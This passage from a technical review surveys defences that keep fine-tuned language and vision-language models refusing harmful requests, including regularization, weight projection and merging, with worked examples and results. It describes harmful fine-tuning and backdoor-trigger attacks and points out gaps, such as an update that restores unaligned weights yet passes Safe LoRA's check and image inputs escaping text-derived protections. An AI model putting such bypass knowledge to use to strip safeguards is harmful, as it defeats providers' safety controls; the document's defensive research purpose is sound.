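R measures how far the model has moved from its aligned state, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The simplest choice for R is half the sum of the squared changes in all weights, which treats every weight alike. In their robot study, Huang and colleagues tried a refined version of this with the same setting for all parts of the model. It raised the success rate from 13.5 to 26.5 percent on SimplerEnv and from 83.0 to 88.0 percent on LIBERO-90. They then developed a version that holds the image encoders close to their original weights and gives the language layers more freedom. A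 provider trying to preserve refusals would probably want to constrain the language layers more than the image encoders.

Other penalties are more selective.

| Penalty | What it keeps close to the aligned model | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Individual weights that matter for refusals | A calibration set and an importance score for every weight |
| Output divergence | The probabilities of the next token | The aligned model's probabilities on chosen inputs |
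| RefusalGuard | The refusal-related part of the hidden states | A refusal subspace taken from the aligned model |

Some penalties instead apply only to weight changes along a safety direction, which is closely related to removing that part of the update after training.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation comes from continual learning. Its penalty is:

R = ½ · sum of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

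Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ⁰ is its value in the aligned model, and Fᵢ is its importance. To estimate Fᵢ for safety, the provider takes a calibration set of harmful requests paired with refusals. For each pair, it computes how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the log-probability of the refusal, then squares these numbers and averages them.

For example, suppose a calibration set contains two refusals, and the gradients are 3 and −3 for weight *a* and 0.5 and −0.5 for weight *b*. Averaging the squared gradients gives an importance of 9 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*, whereas averaging the gradients without squaring them would give zero for both.

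Both weights start at 0.5, and the customer's task would be best served if both were 1.5:

L_task = ½(a − 1.5)² + ½(b − 1.5)²

With λ = 1, the total loss is lowest when each weight has moved by 1/(1 + F). The table compares this with no penalty and with a penalty that gives both weights an importance of 1. The last column gives the estimated damage to refusals, ½(9 × (change in a)² + 0.25 × (change in b)²).

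| Penalty | Change in a | Change in b | Remaining task loss | Estimated damage to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 4.63 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.16 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Training can still change b almost freely to fit the task, while a barely moves. An equal penalty on both could also reduce the damage to 0.13, but it would have to be so strong that training would lower the task loss only from 1.00 to 0.70.

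In real models, the estimate is accurate only for small changes, and it treats each weight separately even though refusals depend on many weights acting together. The importance scores also depend on the calibration set, so if it contains only text, they may miss weights that matter for refusing requests with images. Wang, Che and colleagues tested both this method and SPPFT on six visual tasks, which gives a better idea of what a customer gives up by using them.

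### Keeping the output distribution close

A provider can penalize changes in the model's output probabilities instead of changes in its weights. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the aligned and fine-tuned models, which is zero when those probabilities are identical.

A fixed KL penalty has an obvious problem. If it is weak, harmful examples can override it, and if it is strong, the model can't learn the customer's task. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, propose adaptive regularization, which varies the strength with the estimated risk of each training batch:

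L = (1 − β) · L_task + β · KL
β = 0.1 + 0.8 · s

The risk score s ranges from 0 to 1. For a clearly harmful batch (s = 1), training puts 10 percent of the weight on the customer's answers and 90 percent on staying close to the aligned model (β = 0.9). For a harmless batch with s = 0.05, β is 0.14, so the model learns almost normally.

The score can come from a simple classifier applied to the aligned model's hidden state at the end of the request, before the model generates a response. Alternatively, a separate language model can rate the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The classifier takes much less compute to run.

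Goel and colleagues tested the method on five text-only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the harshest test, they trained each model for 20 epochs on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers from the HEx-PHI dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning raised attack success to 96–97 percent. Adaptive regularization kept it between 1.7 and 9.1 percent, close to the models' original rates of 0.3 to 8.7 percent.

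Constrained fine-tuning, a simpler method, did nearly as well as the adaptive method on some models. It applies a fixed constraint that is strongest on the first few words of each answer, where a refusal usually begins. After constrained fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 4.3 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 3.7 percent for the adaptive method, and the rate was 6.7 percent for both methods on Llama 3.2 3B. The adaptive method had a clearer advantage on Qwen2.5 7B, where its rate was 5.7 percent, compared with 13.7 percent for constrained fine-tuning.

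The training data in this test contained nothing useful to learn, so a method that blocked all learning would have scored perfectly. A more demanding backdoor test used 300 examples, half pairing harmful requests with refusals and half pairing harmful requests that included a trigger phrase with compliant answers. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests containing the trigger after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 21.0 percent after constrained fine-tuning and 3.7 percent with the adaptive method.

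Adaptive regularization was less effective when 100 training examples taught the models to act as an "absolutely obedient agent". Attack success on Qwen2.5 7B rose from 3.4 to 16.0 percent with regularization, compared with 22.8 percent without any defense. Such examples teach general obedience more than any particular harm, which may make their risk harder to detect.

This weakness matters for harmless customer data, which can also make a model more compliant. A batch of dog photographs should receive a low risk score, so the method would apply its weakest penalty. The penalty also compares the two models only on the customer's inputs. If the aligned model would have answered a dog photograph with a full sentence, the penalty discourages the short breed name the customer wants. It doesn't directly check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A provider could add safety prompts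 to the comparison, similar to how Dark Experience Replay matches stored logits.

The direction of the KL divergence also affects the strength of the regularization. Suppose the aligned model has a 95 percent chance of beginning a refusal and the fine-tuned model has a 50 percent chance. The divergence is 0.49 when measured from the aligned model and 0.83 when measured from the fine-tuned one. Goel and colleagues give one direction in their main definition and the other in their implementation description, so anyone reproducing the method would need to check which one the code uses.

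To avoid running two models during training, the researchers compute the aligned model's outputs once and store them. They estimate that 300 examples of 2,048 tokens each would take about 74 gigabytes. Short answers could take much less space, because the penalty applies only to answer tokens and a provider could store the outputs for those alone. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the outputs for 5,000 breed names of five tokens each would then take about 3.2 gigabytes.

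### Protecting refusal-related activations

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, penalize changes inside the model. They freeze all the original weights and train small modules that edit the hidden states at selected layers. For a hidden state h, the edited state is:

h̃ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + c − Rh)

R and W are small matrices and c is a vector, all learned from the customer's data. Before training, the researchers identify a few directions in the aligned model's hidden states that are associated with refusal. These directions form a safety subspace. If P is the matrix that extracts the part of a vector lying in that subspace, the penalty is:

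L_geom = average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

If an edit moves a hidden state by 0.3 along a refusal direction and by 0.9 along a direction at right angles to it, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. The larger movement adds nothing to it. Training on the customer's task can therefore move hidden states in most directions without penalty.

The penalty is computed on the customer's data but can also affect other inputs. Every edit is a combination of the rows of R. If training makes all those rows perpendicular to the refusal directions, no edit at that layer can change the state along those directions, even for a harmful request absent from training. Later layers may still respond differently because they receive the whole edited state.

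To test the method, Asif and Amiri fine-tuned text-only models on 10 harmful examples. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Circuit Breaker and RepBend are existing methods that reshape how a model represents harmful requests. The fourth column gives the share of answers to AdvBench requests that received the highest or near-highest harmfulness rating.

| Method | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Most severe harm ratings, AdvBench | Math accuracy |
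|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5% | 75.0% | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 23.0% | 27.0% | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 12.0% | 14.5% | 28.0% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9% | 1.8% | 21.0% | 67.0% |

RefusalGuard has by far the lowest attack success rates, and results for Gemma 2 9B were similar. But the harm ratings are hard to reconcile with these rates, because fewer than 1 percent of the attacks succeeded while 21 percent of the answers were rated among the most harmful. Either some answers combined a refusal with harmful content, or at least one of the two measures is unreliable.

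The method's math accuracy was also 9 points below LoRA's on Llama and 10 points below on Gemma, and the gap was about 6 points on two other tests. The models had not been trained on math in this experiment, so slower learning of a math task can't explain the gap. This suggests that the edits themselves interfered with general ability, although the comparison omits the original models' scores.

In the same experiment, attack success rose when the researchers trained the same kind of editing modules without the penalty, even though every original weight stayed frozen. The modules changed the hidden states, and the frozen layers after them processed the new values. A projector trained on a customer's images could affect a frozen backbone in a similar way, since it also changes the vectors the backbone processes.

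Both of these 2026 methods would need changes before a provider could use them on a VLM. The risk classifier would have to work on requests whose harm lies partly in the image. RefusalGuard would have to derive its refusal directions from requests with images as well as from text, since the text-derived direction works less well once an image is attached. It would also have to extend its edits to the image vectors' positions or keep the projector frozen. Otherwise, image training could change the hidden states in ways the penalty does not measure.

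## Can the unsafe part of a weight update be projected away?

Projection splits a weight update into two perpendicular parts and deletes the one judged unsafe, so it is stricter than a penalty such as RefusalGuard's. Developers of projection methods report that text-only models still refuse harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning, with little loss of task accuracy, but a later comparison by other researchers found much smaller benefits. A projection estimated from text may also fail to protect refusals when the user attaches an image.

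Suppose a layer has only two weights, and researchers have chosen the direction v = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. Fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ = (1, 2). The part of this change along v is:

(v · Δ)v = (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2)v = 2v = (1.6, 1.2)

The rest is (1, 2) − (1.6, 1.2) = (−0.6, 0.8). Multiplying any change by the matrix vvᵀ gives its part along v. The identity matrix I leaves every vector unchanged, so multiplying the change by I − vvᵀ gives the rest. Both vvᵀ and I − vvᵀ are projection matrices, which are unrelated to a VLM's projector.

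The part to delete depends on what v represents. If researchers believe that movement along v is safe, they keep the component along v, (1.6, 1.2). If they believe that refusals depend on v, they keep the perpendicular component, (−0.6, 0.8).

| Method | What the provider measures | What the method restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Weights of an aligned and an unaligned model | After training, removes movement away from the alignment directions in some layers |
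| AsFT | Weights of an aligned and an unaligned model | During training, penalizes movement away from the alignment direction |
| SaLoRA | Layer outputs on harmful prompts with refusals | During training, blocks changes to a layer's output along certain directions |
| GuardSpace | Layer inputs on harmful prompts | During training, blocks changes to a layer's output for those inputs |

### Safe LoRA

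Developers of open models often publish both a base model, which only continues text, and a chat model with safety training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use the difference between the two as a guide to which weight changes are safe. For each layer, they compute:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned
Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Ĉ projects onto the space spanned by V's columns. After LoRA training, the provider computes ĈΔW for each layer and measures its cosine similarity to ΔW. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, ĈΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise the layer keeps its whole update, including the part outside the space.

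In the two-weight example, V has a single column, v = (0.8, 0.6), and Ĉ is vvᵀ. The update (1, 2) has a similarity of 0.89 to its projection. With τ = 0.35, the value Hsu and colleagues used for a dialogue summarization task, the provider would keep all of it. The update (−0.4, 1.2) has a similarity of 0.32, so the provider would replace it with its projection, (0.32, 0.24).

### Do the formulas do what they should?

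The exact formula has a problem with square matrices. Hsu and colleagues added LoRA only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns in Llama 2 7B. If such a V is invertible, then:

Ĉ = V · V⁻¹ · (Vᵀ)⁻¹ · Vᵀ = I

The projection then removes nothing. If V is not invertible, the inverse in the formula does not exist. To get a projection that removes something, the provider would have to keep only V's strongest directions or apply the formula to matrices with more rows than columns.

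Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report that the exact version worked. After training on purely harmful data, the model had a harmfulness score of 1.18 with the exact version and 4.66 without a defense, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their code must therefore have computed something other than the identity, perhaps because inverting a nearly singular matrix introduced numerical errors.

Their main results use a faster approximation, which takes about 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2:

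C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. C is not a projection matrix, because it also rescales the part it should keep. If V is a single column of length 0.1, C equals 0.1 times the exact projection, so it also removes 90 percent of the "safe" part. The shrinkage can be far greater in a large matrix. If V stretched all 4,096 directions by the same factor of 0.1, C would multiply every update by about 0.0016. The similarity test would not detect this, because cosine similarity ignores length.

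Applying C may therefore nearly reset a layer to its aligned weights. Consistent with this, when Hsu and colleagues applied C to every layer of the model trained on harmful data, it had an attack success rate of 3.03 percent and scored 6.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. Before fine-tuning, the model had the same attack success rate and an MT-Bench score of 6.31. If C does nearly reset layers, Safe LoRA works mostly because it chooses the right layers to reset, and much less because it separates safe from unsafe changes within a layer.

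### An update that undoes alignment

The exact formula also has a gap that doesn't depend on the shape of V. Suppose fine-tuning produces the update ΔW = −V. The new weights are W_aligned − V = W_unaligned, so the model has lost all of its alignment. The projection gives:

Ĉ(−V) = −V(VᵀV)⁻¹(VᵀV) = −V

An update that exactly reverses alignment is identical to its projection, so their similarity is 1 and the provider keeps the update at any threshold below 1. For example, if the aligned weights are (2.8, 1.6) and the unaligned weights are (2, 1), the update (−0.8, −0.6) restores the unaligned weights.

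Safe LoRA thus treats a change as safe if it lies in the space of alignment changes, whichever way it points within that space. The approximate formula also gives V and −V the same similarity, which can be below 1 when V stretches some directions much more than others.

Ordinary training may rarely produce anything like −V. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples and compared the resulting updates with the alignment direction. The cosine similarity averaged 0.0006, so the models became unsafe by moving in other directions. So although the guarantee does not cover −V, this gap is not a known cause of failure.

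### AsFT's penalty

Safe LoRA treats a similarity of 0.34 very differently from one of 0.36. Yang and colleagues argue that such abrupt changes disrupt what the model has learned across layers. Their method, AsFT, applies a gradual penalty during training instead:

L = L_task + λ · ‖(I − Ĉ)ΔW‖

For the update (1, 2), the part perpendicular to the alignment direction is (−0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so the penalty is λ. The part along the direction is not penalized. AsFT would not penalize −V either, just as Safe LoRA leaves it unchanged.

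To justify the penalty, Yang and colleagues shifted the weights of three models by increasing amounts and recorded when each became unsafe. Llama 2 stayed safe up to a shift of 0.129 along the alignment direction but only 0.0099 along a harmful one, a ratio of 13. The ratio was larger for Qwen 2 and Gemma 2. However, large enough shifts along the alignment direction also made the models unsafe, and the penalty does not limit those shifts.

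It is less clear that the alignment direction explains AsFT's success. Two unrelated directions among billions of weights are almost always nearly at right angles, so the low similarity of harmful updates does not set them apart from harmless ones. If the alignment direction is one long list of all the weight differences, nearly all of any update lies away from it. AsFT's penalty would then resemble an ordinary penalty on the size of the whole update. (If the provider instead builds Ĉ layer by layer, square matrices cause the same trouble as in Safe LoRA: Ĉ = I, and the penalty is zero.)

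Yang and colleagues also tried penalizing only movement along the alignment direction, but this did not reduce harmful answers. They take this as evidence that the direction matters. But if updates hardly move along it, such a penalty would have little effect whether or not the direction matters. Comparing AsFT with an equally strong penalty on the whole update would be a better test.

### SaLoRA protects a layer's output

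A provider can't use V if the model's developer never released an unaligned version. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, work from the aligned model's behavior instead. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the model and record each layer's outputs. They then find the 32 directions that account for most of those outputs and store them as the columns of a matrix U. During training, the layer computes:

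output = W′x + (I − UUᵀ)BAx

W′ is the original matrix, slightly corrected so that the model starts out unchanged. If (0.8, 0.6) is one of the protected directions and BA produces the vector (1, 2), the layer adds only (−0.6, 0.8). For any given input x, training cannot change this layer's output along the protected directions.

This guarantee does not extend to the whole model. Training changes the other parts of the output, so the next layer receives a different input, and W′ can turn that difference into a change in the output along U.

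To test whether the protection works in practice, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognize harmful exchanges from the internal states of Llama 2 Chat 7B, then applied the same classifiers after fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA reduced the classifiers' accuracy by more than 10 percent at every layer, while SaLoRA left it about the same.

The restriction also makes the customer's task harder to learn. With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA learned the task less well than ordinary LoRA. Li and colleagues compensate by using a sample of the task data to choose the starting values of B and A. The preparation took about seven minutes for a training run of about three hours.

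### GuardSpace's null space

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, place the projection on the other side of the LoRA matrices, where it acts on a layer's input. They feed harmful prompts to the aligned model, record the inputs x to each layer, and construct a projection matrix P that turns these inputs into zero. Such inputs are said to lie in P's null space. The layer's weight matrix becomes W + BAP. For any input with Px = 0:

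(W + BAP)x = Wx + BA(Px) = Wx + BA · 0 = Wx

The result holds for any values of B and A, so even training on hostile data could not change the layer's response to that input. If the provider applies such a P in every layer it trains, the whole model's response to that input is also unchanged, because each layer receives the same input as before.

In practice, the equality holds only approximately. As the paper defines it, P keeps only directions in which the harmful inputs have no component. If 520 prompts contain 20 tokens each, they produce 10,400 input vectors per layer. In a layer whose inputs have 4,096 entries, that many vectors would usually leave no such direction, so P would be zero and the model could not learn anything. A working version must also keep directions in which the harmful inputs have small components, which makes Px small but not zero.

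New harmful prompts can also differ from those used to build P. In a test where some of the training data was harmful, a P built from 120 prompts left 24.8 percent of answers harmful. With more than about 220 prompts, the share stayed between 4 and 6 percent.

Images create a larger gap of the same kind. Suppose every harmful text prompt gives an input along v = (0.8, 0.6), so that P = I − vvᵀ. The text input x = (4, 3) is 5v, so Px = 0. Attaching an image changes the input to x = (3.7, 3.4), so Px = (−0.3, 0.4), and BA acts on this remainder. Training on dog photographs could therefore change the response to a harmful request with an image attached, even though the response to the same request in text alone is protected.

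Real images probably add such components, both through their own vectors and through the shift in the last token's hidden state that Liu, Shang and colleagues observed. There is no reason to expect a P estimated from text to map these inputs to zero.

SaLoRA has a different weakness with images. Its restriction applies to every input, including image vectors, but U contains the directions that matter for harmful text. If the model relies on other directions to refuse requests with images, training can still change those directions.

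### Results after harmless fine-tuning

The table gives one result for each of the four methods, all for Llama 2 Chat 7B trained with LoRA on harmless text. The safety columns show the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer or, for Safe LoRA, an answer without a refusal keyword.

| Method and training data | Unsafe, before training | Unsafe, ordinary LoRA | Unsafe, with method | Task score, ordinary LoRA | Task score, with method |
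|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, dialogue summaries | 3.0% | 9.7% | 3.9% | 49.6 | 51.0 |
| AsFT, news topics | not reported | 2.4% | 1.6% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| SaLoRA, commonsense questions | 0.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 60.5% | 62.3% |
| GuardSpace, math problems | 2.4% | 8.8% | 2.8% | 24.6% | 26.0% |

Every method kept unsafe answers at or below 4 percent without lowering the task score. The tasks and safety tests differ between rows, so the results don't show which method is best. None of the results includes an over-refusal rate.

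AsFT's row is weak evidence, because ordinary LoRA had hardly affected safety on this task. Zhang and colleagues also tested AsFT on their math problems, where it reduced unsafe answers from 8.8 to 2.4 percent and math accuracy from 24.6 to 23.2 percent. Safe LoRA scored the same as ordinary LoRA on both measures in that test, and again in Yang and colleagues' test on harmless news data. Most likely no layer's similarity fell below the threshold τ, so the method changed nothing. A provider that sets τ once for all customers may get no protection in some jobs.

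Ordinary LoRA training on Alpaca, a large set of general instructions, did more damage to safety, raising the attack success rate to 86.7 percent in Hsu and colleagues' experiment. Safe LoRA reduced it to 6.7 percent. The keyword test probably exaggerates the danger, since the average harmfulness score without the defense was only 2.25 out of 5. Safe LoRA also raised the MT-Bench score from 5.06 to 5.62, but the model had scored 6.31 before fine-tuning, so a method that undid the training would raise the score too. The summarization result is better evidence that Safe LoRA preserves what the model learned from the customer's data, because the original model scored only 34 on that task.

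Li and colleagues found less damage from Alpaca in their own test, which used Llama-Guard 3 to judge the answers. The share of unsafe answers from Llama 2 Chat 7B rose from 0 to 31.7 percent with LoRA at rank 32, compared with 14.5 percent for Safe LoRA and 4.4 percent for SaLoRA. The test prompts and the prompts used to compute U both came from AdvBench, which gives SaLoRA an advantage.

For Mistral 7B, SaLoRA's rate of 36.5 percent was below the 47.8 percent measured before fine-tuning. SaLoRA therefore made the model refuse more often than it originally did. Without an over-refusal test, it is impossible to tell whether the model also refuses harmless requests more often.

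### What if safety and the task use the same directions?

All of these methods assume that a model can learn the task without using the directions that refusals depend on. If the two overlap, deleting the unsafe part of an update also deletes something the customer needs. Suppose the dog-breed task requires the change (1, 2), and refusals depend on the direction (0.8, 0.6). Removing the part of the change along that direction leaves (−0.6, 0.8), which has a fifth of the original squared length. In general, if the cosine similarity between the required change and the protected direction is c, a fraction 1 − c² of the squared length remains.

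*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses of both weights and activations that found substantial overlap between directions related to safety and directions related to usefulness. On this view, no separate linear subspace contains a model's safety.

Kim and colleagues respond by changing the coordinates used to describe a layer's weights. For example, if a layer has weights a and b, and refusals depend on 0.8a + 0.6b, freezing a does not protect refusals because training can still change b. But if the provider describes the layer by p = 0.8a + 0.6b and q = −0.6a + 0.8b, it can freeze p and train q without affecting refusals. Their method, WSR-Tune, derives such coordinates from the model's activations on harmful prompts with refusals, then freezes the ones that most affect the refusals.

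In tests on a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B, freezing 10 percent of the ordinary weights during fine-tuning reduced the average score for unsafe behavior from 53.8 to 34.0, and freezing half reduced it to 18.4. Freezing 10 percent of the new coordinates reduced it to 14.7. Better coordinates can therefore make protection much more efficient, but if the task itself requires a change in p, the provider still has to choose between the task and safety.

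*CSULoRA* (2026) softens Safe LoRA's all-or-nothing choice. It keeps the part of an update inside the alignment subspace and gradually weakens the rest instead of deleting it, so useful changes outside the subspace can partly survive. But because it keeps everything inside the subspace, it also appears to leave −V untouched.

### Updating the protected directions during training

SaLoRA, GuardSpace and WSR-Tune all choose what to protect before training starts. But the directions that matter for refusals may change as the weights change. *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore re-estimates those directions every 16 training steps.

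For each estimate, the model answers harmful prompts, and a second model, Llama-Guard 3, judges the answers. The researchers use these judgments to estimate how a small change in each weight would affect safety. For each weight matrix, they extract the few directions (E₁, E₂ and so on) that affect safety most, and orient each one so that moving the weights along it improves safety.

ASCENT then makes a small change that should improve safety. In the following task updates, it treats each direction according to its sign. If an update moves by cᵢ along Eᵢ, the method replaces cᵢ with:

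cᵢ, if cᵢ ≥ 0
cᵢ / (1 + λwᵢ²), if cᵢ < 0

Here wᵢ is the relative importance of the direction. With λ = 25 and wᵢ = 0.6, a movement of −0.5 shrinks to −0.05, while a movement of +0.5 is unchanged. Fine-tuning on the customer's task can therefore move the weights freely along a safety-related direction, as long as the movement doesn't make the model less safe. This also addresses the problem with −V, because the method no longer treats backward movement along a safety direction like forward movement.

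Qi and colleagues compared ASCENT with three of the projection methods on four ordinary text tasks: summarization, news topics, math, and science questions. The table shows attack success averaged over all four tasks and accuracy averaged over the last three.

| Training | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success, Qwen3 30B | Accuracy, Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
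| None | 24.0% | 79.5% | 25.5% | 90.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.5% | 88.7% | 30.9% | 95.1% |
| Safe LoRA | 29.0% | 87.0% | 28.1% | 94.1% |
| SaLoRA | 32.1% | 88.0% | 28.4% | 93.9% |
| GuardSpace | 30.3% | 88.3% | 27.5% | 94.8% |
| ASCENT | 6.6% | 89.7% | 8.9% | 95.9% |

The older methods did worse here than in their developers' own tests. On Llama 3.1, Safe LoRA prevented about half of the rise in attack success, GuardSpace about a third and SaLoRA about a seventh. Qi and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may not have chosen the best settings for the others. Still, the methods ranked differently on the two models, and a provider should not expect the near-complete protection that the original papers report.

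Most of ASCENT's advantage comes from actively training the model to be safer, which the older methods do not attempt. Across eight combinations of model and task, the safety-improving change alone cut attack success by an average of 13.4 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but it also lowered task scores. Adding the sign-based rule increased the reduction to 20.2 points and restored the task scores. Re-estimating the directions to keep them current brought the reduction to 24.4 points, so this step accounts for about a sixth of the total.

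ASCENT's main results do not include a test for over-refusal, which is a serious omission for a method that adds safety training.

### What a version for VLMs would need

The experiments above all used text. Qi and colleagues' comparison also included Gemma 3 12B, which accepts images, but they fine-tuned and tested it on text tasks. The closest evidence from VLMs is for Wang, Che and colleagues' Harmonious Parameter Adaptation, which includes an orthogonality constraint as one of its steps.

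To use Safe LoRA or AsFT on a VLM, a provider would need a suitable unaligned model, preferably a checkpoint of the same VLM from just before safety training, which could be subtracted from one taken just after. Subtracting the text-only base model from the backbone of a finished VLM would give a V that mixes the effects of safety training with everything the backbone learned about images.

A provider without such checkpoints could make an unaligned copy by training the VLM briefly on harmful image requests with compliant answers. Hsu and colleagues found that a text model made unsafe this way worked about as well as the official base model. Yang and colleagues tried a version of AsFT that uses harmful data to find the directions to avoid. It left an average of 9.0 percent of answers unsafe in a test with contaminated data, compared with 3.2 percent for the standard version and 14.8 percent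 without a defense.

For SaLoRA and GuardSpace, the provider would have to include harmful requests with images when estimating the protected directions, and record hidden states at both image and text positions. The provider would also have to freeze the projector, as with RefusalGuard, and the image encoder, so that a harmful picture still produced the same inputs that were used to build P.

Before training, the provider could check P on harmful image requests that the provider did not use to build P, by measuring the share of each input x's squared length that remains in Px. If the share is near zero for text but 30 percent for images, the guarantee does not cover images.

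Extending P to cover images could interfere with fine-tuning, however, because harmful and harmless pictures share most of their visual features, such as edges, colors and common objects. If P removes every direction that appears in harmful pictures, the LoRA matrices may receive too little information about dog photographs to learn the breeds. SaLoRA would avoid this problem because it leaves the inputs intact, but the output directions it protects could overlap with those the model uses to describe images. ASCENT would need a judge with access to the picture, because an answer such as "mix the two bottles on the left" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the bottles contain.

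## Can safety be restored after training by merging or resetting weights?

After a customer's fine-tuning job finishes, the provider has the weights of both the aligned model and the fine-tuned model. Merging averages the two sets, while resetting restores some of the aligned model's weights and keeps the fine-tuned values for the rest. Neither method requires further training of the customer's model, and the provider can try a different mixture if the result is unsatisfactory.

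Researchers have tested both merging and resetting weights on VLMs. Merging kept the attack success rate near 1 percent in two experiments, but one of the merged models lost a good deal of visual accuracy. Resetting a small share of each layer's weights reversed most of the safety loss from six rounds of visual fine-tuning. Several refinements have so far been tested only on text models.

### Linear merging

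The simplest merge uses one number, λ, for every weight in the model:

merged weight = (1 − λ) × aligned weight + λ × fine-tuned weight

Setting λ = 0 gives the provider the aligned model, and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. With LoRA, the merged weights are W + λBA, so merging with the original model shrinks the customer's update BA by a constant factor.

Both models need the same architecture, because the formula combines weights by their position. Their internal units also need to be in corresponding positions. Two networks trained separately from random starting values can do the same job with their units in a different order, so row 12 of one matrix may correspond to row 3,000 of the other, and averaging them would be useless. A fine-tuned model avoids this problem because its weights have moved only a little from the original model's. In a VLM, the provider should also merge the projector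 if the customer's training changed it. Otherwise the merged backbone would receive image vectors meant for a different backbone.

The model's behavior does not change linearly with λ, even though its weights do. Suppose a model always writes the word with the highest score. For a harmful request, the "refusal lead" is the score of the first word of a refusal minus the score of the best alternative. The "breed lead" is the same difference for the correct breed in a dog photograph. The table shows one weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.50 to 0.90, with both leads changing at a constant rate for simplicity.

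| λ | Merged weight | Refusal lead | Harmful request | Breed lead | Dog's breed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.5 | Refused | −2.0 | Wrong |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 2.25 | Refused | −0.5 | Wrong |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.0 | Refused | 1.0 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.25 | Answered | 2.5 | Right |
| 1 | 0.90 | −1.5 | Answered | 4.0 | Right |

The model learns the breed at λ = 0.33 and loses the refusal at λ = 0.70, so any value in between gives both the breed and the refusal. If the refusal had disappeared at 0.2, no value of λ would have worked. In a real model, the leads change nonlinearly with λ because each layer's output passes through the layers after it, so the provider has to find a good λ by testing.

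### How much does shrinking the update help?

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested this on three text-only models. They used LoRA to train each model on four harmless tasks: reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use. They tried λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and kept the value with the best task score on validation data.

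They also tried two more elaborate merges. SLERP moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), it gives (0.71, 0.71), which has the original length, while a straight average gives (0.5, 0.5), which is shorter. DARE deletes a random share of the weight changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, with attack success measured on AdvBench. The medical score measures how similar the model's answers are to those of doctors.

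| Llama 3 8B | Medical score | Attack success, medical | Reasoning accuracy | Attack success, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.524 | 0.0% | 61.3% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.571 | 30.1% | 67.8% | 4.3% |
| Linear merge | 0.574 | 0.3% | 69.2% | 0.6% |
| DARE | 0.576 | 5.6% | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| SLERP | 0.579 | 5.8% | 68.7% | 1.2% |

On the medical task, linear merging removed nearly all the damage and kept the full gain in task score. Merging also restored most of the model's ability to follow detailed formatting instructions, which fine-tuning had weakened.

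The gap between 0.3 and 5.8 percent on the medical task more likely comes from the different λ selected for each method than from a difference between linear merging and SLERP themselves. LoRA changes a model's weights only slightly, so the angle between the old and new weights is tiny, and SLERP's arc almost coincides with the straight line of linear merging. The selection procedure used only task scores, which were nearly equal, and left out safety, which differed greatly. A provider should therefore measure both task performance and safety when choosing λ.

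The benefit was smaller for Qwen2.5 7B. On HEx-PHI, the attack success rate after reasoning training fell from 17.9 to 12.3 percent, compared with 9.1 percent before fine-tuning. After tool-use training, it rose slightly, from 8.1 to 9.4 percent. Farn and colleagues used only harmless data and did not test jailbreak prompts.

Keeping the update small during training does not reliably substitute for shrinking it afterwards. Weight decay pulls trained weights toward zero, so with LoRA it shrinks the update. After reasoning training with weight decay, 15.4 percent of AdvBench attacks on Llama 3 succeeded, more than three times the rate after ordinary fine-tuning.

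### Merging two VLMs

Lee and colleagues merged VLMs for a different purpose. Their VLM built from Llama 2 Chat had never learned to refuse harmful requests with images, so an average with an earlier version could not have restored such refusals. They made two further models from it. One was the version trained afterwards on VLGuard, which hardly ever gave harmful answers but refused 73.2 percent of XSTest's harmless questions. The other, which they called Chatty, received extra training on conversations about images, from a dataset called WildVision-Chat. They then combined the two:

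merged weights = α × safety-trained weights + (1 − α) × Chatty weights

Raising α lowered both attack success and visual accuracy. The researchers scored each merge by averaging its accuracy with the share of attacks that failed, and α = 0.4 scored highest. They seem to have chosen α on the same benchmarks they report, so the results may be slightly inflated.

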